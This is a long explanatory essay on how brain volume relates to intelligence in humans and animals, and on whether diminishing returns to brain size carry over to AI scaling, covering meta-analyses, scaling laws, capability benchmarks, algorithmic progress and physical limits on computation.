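Before brain scanners existed, researchers measured heads from the outside. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a review that put the correlation between such measurements and intelligence at about 0.19. Magnetic resonance imaging then let researchers measure the brain itself. The first such study, published in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students.

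Later estimates were much lower. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found a correlation of 0.33 in 2005, and a larger one by Jakob Pietschnig and others found 0.24 in 2015. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) updated the 2015 analysis with 194 separate samples and more than 26,000 people. The correlation among healthy people was again 0.24, with no clear difference between men and women or between children and adults.

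The largest samples come from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) analysed scans of 13,608 people over 40. After controlling for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry, it found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. Scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher for each additional 100 cm³ of volume, or 0.17 when the measurement left out the fluid inside the skull. (One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test.) *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from 18,426 people and a broader set of tests, and found a correlation of 0.276.

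These results aren't fully independent. Both Biobank analyses draw on the same volunteers, and the 2022 meta-analysis includes some of the same data.

### Publication bias and poor tests

Small studies give erratic results. If the true correlation is 0.24, about 95% of studies of 40 people will find a correlation between about −0.08 and 0.51. Researchers are more likely to write up striking results, and journals are more likely to accept them. This publication bias makes the published average too high. Nave and colleagues note that in the 2015 meta-analysis the correlation was 0.30 in published reports but only 0.17 in unpublished data. They avoided this bias in their own study by registering their analysis plan in advance and reporting the result whatever it was.

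The gap was smaller in the 2022 data, at 0.25 against 0.21 for healthy people, and could be due to chance. But Pietschnig and colleagues found that correlations had fallen over the years, and two methods of adjusting for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.20 or 0.21.

Poor tests have the opposite effect, because random error in the scores weakens the measured correlation. The Biobank reasoning test has 13 questions and lasts two minutes, and people who took it twice got scores that correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. When Nave and colleagues corrected for this unreliability, their correlation between brain size and test score rose from 0.19 to as much as 0.25. Cox and colleagues reduced the error by combining four tests and estimating the general ability behind them.

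The meta-analysis mostly shows the same pattern. Tests that measure general intelligence very well gave an average correlation of 0.31, and good ones gave 0.19. The weakest tests were an exception at 0.33, but that figure comes from only seven samples and could be far off.

Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that the true correlation is about 0.40 with excellent tests. Pietschnig and colleagues checked this by running 432 defensible versions of their own analysis, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s. A value between 0.2 and 0.3 seems most likely, perhaps slightly higher for an ideal test.

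A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Davis was wrong if he meant that no relationship exists, but right that brain size is a very poor predictor of a particular person's intelligence.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

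The correlation might not reflect any effect of brain size. Good food and health care in childhood could produce both larger brains and higher scores. Causation could also run the other way, if mental activity enlarges the brain. The Biobank data give another reason not to read too much into volume. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, had the strongest link with scores (0.13), but the volume of fluid, which doesn't process information, had almost as strong a link (0.05) as white matter, the brain's wiring (0.06).

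Comparing siblings rules out many of these alternatives, since siblings share parents and usually a home. It also rules out a less obvious one, that the correlation comes from who marries whom. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their descendants would inherit genes for both traits, even if neither trait affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherited more of the genes for intelligence than a sibling did would be no more likely to have inherited more of the genes for a large head.

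Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used scans of about 1,000 twins and siblings and found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence, after correcting for unreliable measurement. In a second sample of almost 2,700 people, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Lee and colleagues note that earlier sibling studies had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. But each of those studies had fewer than 100 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation this small. With 36 pairs and a true within-family correlation of 0.18, a study would detect the link only about one time in five.

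Genes provide another test, which Lee and Morris (2025) describe in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*. If brain size affects intelligence, every genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores at least slightly. But a variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could, for example, improve the connections between neurons instead. Geneticists had found 24 places in the genome with a clear effect on brain volume, and at all 24 the variant for a larger brain was associated with higher scores. Of 243 places with a clear effect on intelligence, only 62 per cent affected brain volume in the same direction.

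We would expect this asymmetry if brain size were one of many causes of intelligence. But Lee and Morris add that the perfect agreement weakened once larger studies found more variants. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

A related method, Mendelian randomisation, treats inherited genetic variants like random assignment in an experiment. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genes for a larger head in infancy go with better test scores, while genes for greater weight or length at birth do not. General growth is therefore less likely to explain the link. Together, the sibling and genetic studies make a small causal effect probable.

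### Equal ability in unequal brains

Men have larger brains than women on average. Cox and colleagues cite a difference of 1.41 standard deviations, or roughly 130 cm³ in their sample. If only volume mattered, the rate Nave and colleagues found would give men an average lead of about 3 IQ points. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes the sex difference in mean intelligence as very small or absent.

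Men's and women's equal average scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because some test makers have deliberately removed questions that strongly favoured one sex. The psychologist Richard Lynn and a few others have also reported a male lead of 3 to 5 points, about what the difference in brain volume would predict, but other researchers dispute their findings. If the averages really are equal, other features of the brain probably compensate for women's smaller average brain volume. For example, women have a thicker cortex on average. The correlation between brain size and test scores is about the same within each sex, but it may not predict differences between the sexes.

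People who lack a large part of the brain are a more extreme case. In 2020, Salomi Asaridou and colleagues described a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere, the side that handles most language in most people. She learned to talk late, but during her school years her language was normal and she read single words exceptionally well. Her spatial, number and reasoning skills were average or better.

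A 2014 case report in the journal *Brain* described a Chinese woman with no cerebellum, which normally contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. She had moderate problems with movement and only mild mental impairment. Her case also supports discounting the elephant's enormous cerebellum when comparing species.

Other famous cases are weaker evidence. A French civil servant with a family turned out in 2007 to have a skull filled mostly with fluid, but his IQ was 75. The British paediatrician John Lorber described a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 and "virtually no brain". The case is known mainly from a 1980 magazine article, and Lorber never published the measurements in full. Fluid can also squeeze brain tissue into a thin layer without destroying most of it.

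Doctors write up cases like the girl's because they are surprising. Children who have a hemisphere removed to stop severe epilepsy usually score well below average, although the epilepsy probably explains part of this. The girl's brain, unlike theirs, had developed with one hemisphere from the start. Her case shows that half the usual tissue can be enough for normal ability if it organises itself well. We can't tell from her case what she could have done with a second healthy hemisphere.

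### Guppies and dog breeds

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger and smaller brains, an experiment nobody can do with people. They reported in 2013 that after two generations, fish from the large-brained lines had brains about 9 per cent larger for their body size than fish from the small-brained lines. The researchers trained fish to find food by telling two symbols from four. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but the result for males was inconclusive.

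Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, doubted that one such test could show that the fish had become more intelligent. Later experiments gave the claim more support:

- Large-brained males learned faster to find a female in a maze.
- Large-brained females were no better at learning which colour led to food, but much better at switching when the experimenters reversed the colours.
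- In artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones. Males showed no difference.
- Large-brained females had more neurons, packed about as densely as in the smaller brains.

The larger brains also had drawbacks. In the first experiment, large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Later work found weaker innate immunity and a lifespan about 22 per cent shorter. Yudkowsky's argument about hominins assumes drawbacks of this kind.

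The fish-breeding experiments are the best evidence that changing brain size changes cognition, because the experimenters caused the difference in size. But the large-brained fish may have inherited other changes along with the extra brain tissue. They were also compared with fish bred for small brains, so some of the gap may come from making those fish worse. The experiments also cover only a narrow range of brain sizes.

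Dog breeds cover a much wider range of brain sizes. In 2019, Daniel Horschler and colleagues analysed tests that owners had given at home to more than 7,000 dogs of 74 breeds. In one, the dog had to remember which cup hid some food. In another, the owner forbade the dog to take a treat and timed how long it waited. Breeds with larger brains did better at both, even after the researchers accounted for how closely the breeds were related. On other tests, including some of reasoning and some of how dogs respond to people, brain size made no consistent difference.

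However, the researchers estimated each breed's brain weight from its body weight rather than measuring any brains, so their data can't separate the effects of a large brain from those of a large body. For instance, owners may be stricter about food with dogs tall enough to reach the table. The guppies are therefore better evidence of causation, even though the dogs vary far more in size.

### What ten per cent more brain is worth

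The human figures allow a rough estimate of how many IQ points go with a given difference in brain volume. In the sample that Cox and colleagues used, the average volume of brain tissue was 1,168 cm³ and the standard deviation was 111 cm³. With a correlation of 0.2, the calculation is:

1. Ten per cent of 1,168 cm³ is 117 cm³.
2. This is 117/111, or 1.05 standard deviations of brain volume.
3. The expected difference in test scores is 0.2 × 1.05, or 0.21 standard deviations.
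4. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is about 3.2 points.

The rate of 0.17 standard deviations per 100 cm³ gives almost the same answer, 3.0 points. The figure could be somewhat higher, because the spread of 111 cm³ includes the difference between men and women. Within one sex the spread is only about 91 cm³, which, with the correlation of 0.276, gives about 5 points.

The relationship can't be reliably extrapolated to a brain twice the average size. Such a brain would be 10.5 standard deviations above the mean, and nobody in the data has one anything like that large. Nave and colleagues found that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, at the extremes of the range they did have. The answer also depends on the shape of the curve. With a straight line, as in the calculation above, doubling the brain would add 32 points and give an IQ of 132. If each successive 10 per cent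 added 3.2 points instead, doubling would add only 23. The data aren't sufficient to distinguish between these two curves.

We can test the method by applying it to a smaller brain. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The straight line gives a brain of that size an IQ of about 79, and the alternative curve gives about 63. Unlike chimpanzees, people with such scores can talk, and many hold jobs. The slope among living people is therefore a poor guide to the intelligence of another species, whose brain also differs in organisation. A human brain of twice the size might need different wiring too.

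IQ scores are also a problem because they only show how people rank against others of the same age. Test makers fit these ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. An IQ of 132 means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. It doesn't mean being 32 per cent more intelligent than average, because the scale has no true zero. Scores far above those of the people used to set the scale are meaningless. Bostrom made a similar point, quoted in Bensinger's reply for MIRI, that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might only be extremely good at IQ tests.

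The lack of ratios matters because an elasticity compares percentage changes. If the link is causal, the elasticity of ability with respect to brain size is roughly

correlation × (spread of ability / spread of brain volume)

with both spreads expressed as percentages of the average. For brain volume the spread is 9.5 per cent. For ability it is unknown, so the table tries three values with a correlation of 0.2.

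| Assumed spread of ability | Elasticity | Gain in ability from doubling the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.11 | 8 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 0.32 | 24 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.05 | 107 per cent |

The same weak correlation is thus compatible with both strongly diminishing returns and returns slightly better than proportional. It is weak partly because people's brains differ so little in size. If their abilities differ by much more, most of the variation in ability must come from something other than brain size, however useful extra tissue is.

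### Einstein and the village idiot

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought the two would be almost at the same point on a line that also included mice and chimpanzees, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's very soon afterwards. Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence*.

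Davis agreed that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny beside the difference between a human and a mouse, and called this "true and important". But he denied that AI must therefore progress quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Because minds like Einstein's are rare, scientists know less about what made him exceptional than about the thinking all people share, so even this small improvement could take a long time.

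The history of game-playing programs supports Davis's distinction between distance and time. Felten found that chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year. At that rate, a program takes 36 years to go from a weak amateur rating of 1,000 to 2,800, the level of the best human players. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. The time a program takes to cross the human range seems to depend much more on the method than on the width of the range.

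Bensinger gave a different reason to expect machines to surpass Einstein. If one round of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, he argued, engineers who plan their designs should be able to achieve much more. This is a good argument that better minds are possible without a radically new kind of brain, but a less convincing one that they would be easy to find. Recombination produced one Einstein among more than a billion people, and nobody knows which features of his brain an engineer should copy.

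Einstein's brain was of ordinary size, weighing 1,230 grams when he died at 76, slightly less than the average for a man. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2,000 grams at autopsy, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed just over 1,000. Old autopsy weights are rough and a few famous people are weak evidence, but in the large studies too, brain volume explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in test scores.

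Organisation and learning are the obvious candidates to explain much of the remaining variation. Cox and colleagues tried to capture some of this organisation by combining several measures of grey and white matter, but the combined measures accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in general intelligence, or 14 per cent among the older half of their sample. MRI can't show the connections between individual neurons, which store much of what a person has learned.

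Differences in achievement also exaggerate differences in ability. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that research may depend on several skills multiplied together, such as choosing a good problem, solving it and recognising when to stop. If there are eight such factors, someone 50 per cent better at each will produce about 26 times as much. Einstein also began work when physics had problems ready to be solved, and an equally able person born a century earlier could not have discovered relativity.

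Hardware is therefore a poor explanation of why Einstein achieved more than his neighbours. This supports Davis against anyone who expects larger brains to be automatically more intelligent, but it doesn't show that a much larger brain would be no better. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but a team of people 1.5 metres tall would still lose to them.

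## Whether limits on brains carry over to machines

Comparisons between brains stop at about the human level, because no known brain is organised like a human one but several times larger. Engineers don't have this gap in their evidence, because they have trained artificial neural networks of very different sizes, sometimes keeping everything except size the same. Some of the obstacles that kept brains small don't apply to chips, or apply only at a much larger scale.

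### What stops a brain from growing

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy in adults and 65 per cent in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Great apes spend up to eight hours a day foraging, although their brains use only about 9 per cent of their energy. An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre can draw 200 megawatts, as much as ten million brains. Energy limits machines too, but the limit is far higher and depends on power stations and budgets instead of food.

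The constraints that birth places on human brains do not apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so most human brain growth happens after birth, and a child takes almost two decades to become an adult. The nearest equivalent for a machine is training, which takes months. Developers can then copy the finished system without training it again.

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain because its axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are longer. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Halving the delay would therefore take about four times the width and energy. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for fibres that link the two halves of the brain, a signal travels 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 2,000 kilometres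 in that time.

A machine the size of a continent still might not be able to work like a single brain, because processors are also much faster than neurons. Relative to the speed of the parts, delays are longer in a data centre than in a brain. A chip running at two billion cycles per second completes 1,000 cycles while a signal crosses a 100-metre data hall, but a neuron can fire only a few times while a signal crosses the brain.

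Wiring takes up space as well. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Large brains avoid this by dividing into modules with few long-distance links between them. Even so, the volume of wiring grows faster than that of grey matter. Chips have a similar problem. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by an engineer who considers a sudden explosion possible but unlikely, estimates that a high-end AI chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second but only about 10^12 memory accesses. Programmers therefore try to reuse each number many times once it has reached the processor.

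Brains can't save much space by using thinner axons, because thin axons are noisy. An axon carries a signal by opening channels in its membrane, and random heat motion sometimes opens one. In a thick axon, one accidental opening among many channels makes no difference. Simon Laughlin of Cambridge and his colleagues calculated that in axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

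When the article appeared, the latest transistors had features only 14 nanometres across. Noise affects them too, because a few stray atoms can change how a transistor that small behaves. But digital circuits restore every signal to a 0 or 1, and error-correcting codes catch many of the remaining mistakes, so the limit set by noise is at a much smaller size than in a brain.

Heat is a less certain obstacle for brains. A brain twice as long, wide and high would produce eight times as much heat with only four times as much surface to release it. But blood carries heat away, and elephants and whales evidently cope with their larger brains. A leading AI chip gives off 700 watts or more, about 35 times as much as a brain, from a few square centimetres of silicon. Engineers use liquid cooling and spread the chips out, so heat limits how tightly they can pack chips more than how many they can install.

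Delay, wiring and noise bear more closely on Davis's objection than food, birth and heat do, because they reduce how much thinking each added neuron contributes. Food, birth and heat make a large brain harder to support but don't make it think any worse. Machines have their own versions of delay, wiring and noise, though engineers can change materials and designs in ways that evolution can't.

### The argument from brains to networks

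Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, includes the human brain's abilities and its use of resources among the starting points for forecasting AI. When people use brains to predict what larger networks will do, their argument usually has this form:

1. Brains and artificial neural networks are similar learning systems. Both consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them.
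2. Among brains, adding hardware raises intelligence by a certain amount.
3. Similar learning systems have similar returns to size.
4. Adding hardware to a network will therefore raise its intelligence by a similar amount.

Supporters and sceptics of scaling both argue from brains to machines, but they rely on biology to different degrees. Supporters point out that the human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and otherwise looks much like an enlarged primate brain. If size made most of the difference, a modest enlargement led to language and science. Sceptics point to animals with large brains but no matching ability. Scientific American, for example, says a cow is no smarter than a mouse, although its brain is well over 100 times as large.

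Neither comparison reliably shows how much intelligence extra hardware adds. Human brains changed in organisation as well as size, and humans inherit thousands of years of culture. The claim about cows isn't backed by any test given to both animals. Both sides also depend on the third premise, that evidence from brains applies to machines, so a supporter of scaling can't use the human brain as evidence and then dismiss the elephant because machines aren't animals. The supporter needs a reason why the human case is the better comparison. One fair reason is that primates add neurons almost in proportion to brain mass, while most other mammals don't, but this is better evidence of how much hardware a brain contains than of what the hardware does.

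The third premise is doubtful because brains and networks grow under different conditions. The most important difference may be training. An animal with twice as many neurons doesn't see and hear twice as much, but AI developers usually increase a network's training data along with its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond roughly to the strengths of connections. It learned from 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 for each parameter. An adult human has about 10^14 connections and has lived for about 10^9 seconds, or one second for every 100,000 connections.

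Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes the brain as "severely undertrained". If that is right, larger brains may bring animals poor returns partly for the reason Shulman gives, that animals don't get enough experience to make full use of them. Artificial neural networks would do better for as long as developers could find more useful data, but might then have the same problem.

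Machines are also optimized for a different objective. As Christiano points out, evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas developers train all of a language model's parameters to predict text or solve problems. This should make added hardware more useful for intellectual work, though a network may also become good at little beyond what its developers measure.

A small gain in intelligence may justify building a much larger AI model even if it wouldn't justify a much larger brain, because models can be copied. Each animal has to feed its own brain for life, while a company pays to train a model once and can spread the expense over millions of copies. This explains why developers might keep building larger systems despite diminishing returns, but copying doesn't increase the intelligence gained from each enlargement.

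Finally, engineers can switch to a quite different design, as Chalmers noted, though how much they could gain is disputed. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have similar basic circuits for tasks such as smell and navigation, and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes such convergence as evidence that evolution has already found the good general solutions. It is some evidence, but all of those circuits are made of neurons, and the best design for neurons need not be the best for chips.

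A rough test of the analogy is to compare a brain with a network that has used about as much computation. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26 for the equivalent on AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10^25. It knew far more facts than any person but was not close to doing most skilled jobs. Similar amounts of computation therefore led to very different abilities, which counts against the third premise. (The estimates for the brain are themselves uncertain, and could be wrong by more than the range suggests.)

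### How prediction error falls with compute

Studies of artificial neural networks provide direct evidence that does not depend on an analogy with brains. Most of this evidence comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and about 1.39 if it gives each one a probability of one quarter.

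In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute, the total number of calculations in training. The exponent was small, about −0.05. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord shows that halving the loss therefore requires doubling the compute 20 times, which increases it about a millionfold. He calls this "extreme diminishing returns".

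Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the network and its training data grow.

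The revision also changed how developers used their compute. Kaplan's group had recommended increasing the size of models much faster than the amount of text, but Hoffmann's group found that developers should increase both in about equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced the earlier mistake to experiments with small models, parameters that Kaplan's group had left out of its count, and a fixed warm-up period in training.

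With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and the best balance between N and D, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is training compute. A tenfold increase in compute then works out as follows:

1. At about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly what Chinchilla used, the reducible loss is 0.24 and the total is 1.69 + 0.24 = 1.93.
2. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which leaves 0.17.
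3. The new total is 1.69 + 0.17 = 1.86.

The loss has fallen by less than 4 per cent. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token has risen from 14.5 to 15.6 per cent, and under the formula it cannot exceed 18.5 per cent.

This is a ceiling on prediction, though it looks like the kind Davis expected. Nobody can know what comes after "my sister's name is" without more information, so even a perfect reasoner would have a loss above zero. A small change in average loss can also accompany a large change in ability, because most tokens are easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, while the answer to a long calculation may be only a few tokens in a page of text. Finding out how a lower loss affects ability requires testing models on tasks.

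### How capability rises with compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, controlling for each model's developer and release date. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A score of 50 per cent would rise to 69, and a score of 90 per cent would rise to 95.

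*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores that levels off near 95 per cent, with each further tenfold increase adding only one or two points. That is reasonable evidence about MMLU-Pro, but any test with a maximum score will eventually produce a similar curve, because gains must shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the ability being tested continues to grow.

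Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got around this problem by combining the results of 38 tests and 179 models into one scale with no maximum (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Their method, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses harder tests to compare models that easier tests can no longer distinguish. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rose with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 points for each tenfold increase. That figure comes from only three families of Llama models made by Meta, and the estimates for individual families range from about 0.28 to 0.46.

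METR's time horizon, based on the length of the tasks a system can complete, behaves differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms were nearly the same. The time horizon rose with training compute to the power of about 0.45, so doubling compute lengthened it by 37 per cent. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the returns to hardware alone, though the extra training compute went into more data as well as a larger network. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers estimated many of the time horizons from other tests. Growth also seemed to slow somewhat in the largest models.

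The table below applies these results to three successive tenfold increases in compute, assuming algorithms don't improve. The columns start from convenient values and don't describe one particular model.

| Training compute | Loss | MMLU-Pro score | Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 50% | 1.60 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1.86 | 69% | 1.99 | 2.8 hours |
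| 100 | 1.81 | 83% | 2.37 | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 91% | 2.76 | 23 hours |

A thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 8 per cent and makes the time horizon 23 times as long. It also raises a model from GPT-4's level to slightly above GPT-5's on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The same returns can therefore look very poor or impressive, depending on the measure.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens. Suppose a system fails at each step of a task with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps when ε is 1 per cent. Halving ε doubles that length. As with Ord's count of tasks between mistakes, the length has no upper limit even though the error rate can't fall below zero. A programmer who wants to hand an AI system longer and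 longer projects will therefore keep noticing improvement after one who checks its work every few hours has stopped noticing much.

This explanation is incomplete. If errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, as Fogelson and colleagues suggest, ten times as much compute should make the time horizon only 1.4 times as long, but Whitfill and colleagues found that it became 2.8 times as long. Larger models may reduce the mistakes that ruin long tasks faster than they reduce average errors in predicting text, or they may be better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. The data cover only two families of models, so the difference could also be partly measurement error.

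Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for successful attempts instead of training it only to predict text. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, finds that this training scales "surprisingly poorly" with compute. Most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning, which require more computation for every answer. When the length of the answer is fixed, the improvement is much smaller. Part of the apparent gain in intelligence therefore comes from taking more time, which Davis would have counted separately.

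In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord notes that standard measures of quality improve slowly with resources, but he doesn't conclude that scaling is futile, because the real-world effects of better AI may grow much faster. For instance, a small gain in reliability can make a system worth buying.

### Separating hardware from algorithms

AI models improve because of better algorithms as well as more compute, so the rate of progress does not measure the returns to hardware. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching the performance of late-2024 models with early-2023 methods would have required 7.5 times as much compute. Over roughly the same period, the compute behind the highest-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

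Other estimates give algorithms a larger role. Ho and colleagues calculate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold. The uncertainty comes mostly from how much added compute improves capability. The less it helps, the more of the observed progress must come from algorithms.

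The two causes may not be separable. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs, an older network design that reads text in order while updating a memory, and small transformers, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the new algorithm improved the returns to hardware. The largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the group had to extrapolate a long way to apply the result to modern models.

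The returns to hardware depend on the design in both brains and neural networks, so a single figure for those returns is misleading. A rodent brain and a primate brain gain different numbers of neurons from the same increase in mass, and a transformer and an LSTM gain different amounts of performance from the same increase in compute. Poor returns in one kind of brain or network don't show that a better design would have poor returns too.

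Because people's brains differ so little in size, one would expect only a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence among people, even if intelligence rose with brain size about as much as language models' scores rise with compute. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, whereas a human brain at the 95th percentile of volume is only about 1.4 times as large as one at the 5th. Two language models whose compute differed by a factor of 1.4 would be expected to score around 50 and 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Other differences between them would usually affect their scores far more, since even models from the same developer and period can differ 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into performance.

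None of this shows how much hardware contributed to the latest systems. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, and the developers of the leading 2026 models have not published their training compute. Outsiders can therefore only estimate how much of these models' measured improvement came from larger training runs.

The division matters for forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows towards the end of the decade. On their model, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. But they assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the computing power for experiments, not on the number or ability of the researchers. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so their forecast can't be evidence against one.

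### How much room physics leaves

Computers are still far from Landauer's bound, the best-known physical limit on their efficiency. The bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes ten erasures per calculation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 per joule, so they could improve roughly three-million-fold before reaching that limit. Current chip technology could improve only about 200-fold, and the rest would need a new approach. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the bound.

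The dispute about explosions is partly about how close the brain comes to this limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The essay replies that a millionfold improvement would leave too little energy for each synaptic signal to be reliable, except perhaps in a reversible computer with severe disadvantages in size or error correction. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^13 per joule, and that a chip might need 100 times as many calculations to do the same work. If so, today's chips are at best about as efficient as brains, and their advantage is that they can use far more power.

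Light in an optical fibre already travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so no technology can send a signal more than about 1.5 times as fast as that. To reduce delays further, engineers can only shorten the distance or arrange the work so that distant parts communicate less.

Forethought combines its estimates for software, chips and energy into a total, which it presents as a rough research note:

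| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^12 |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's bound | about 10^6 |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | about 10^5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10^9 |

The factors multiply, so software and chips together allow an increase of about 10^18 times, and all four rows together allow about 10^32 times. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The energy estimate is based on the assumptions that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

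The figure for software is the weakest. Forethought assumes that OpenAI would train a future GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning, and that each operation would be about as useful as one in a brain. It then multiplies that 100,000 by 10^4 to 10^10 for improvements on the brain itself. This gives a range of 10^9 to 10^15, and 10^12 is the midpoint on a log scale. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for its GPT-6 models, so nobody outside the company can check the starting assumption.

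Much of this room could be useless for building a more intelligent individual system. Light takes over 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers that collected all the Sun's energy would have to work more like a large population than like the parts of one brain. Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit.

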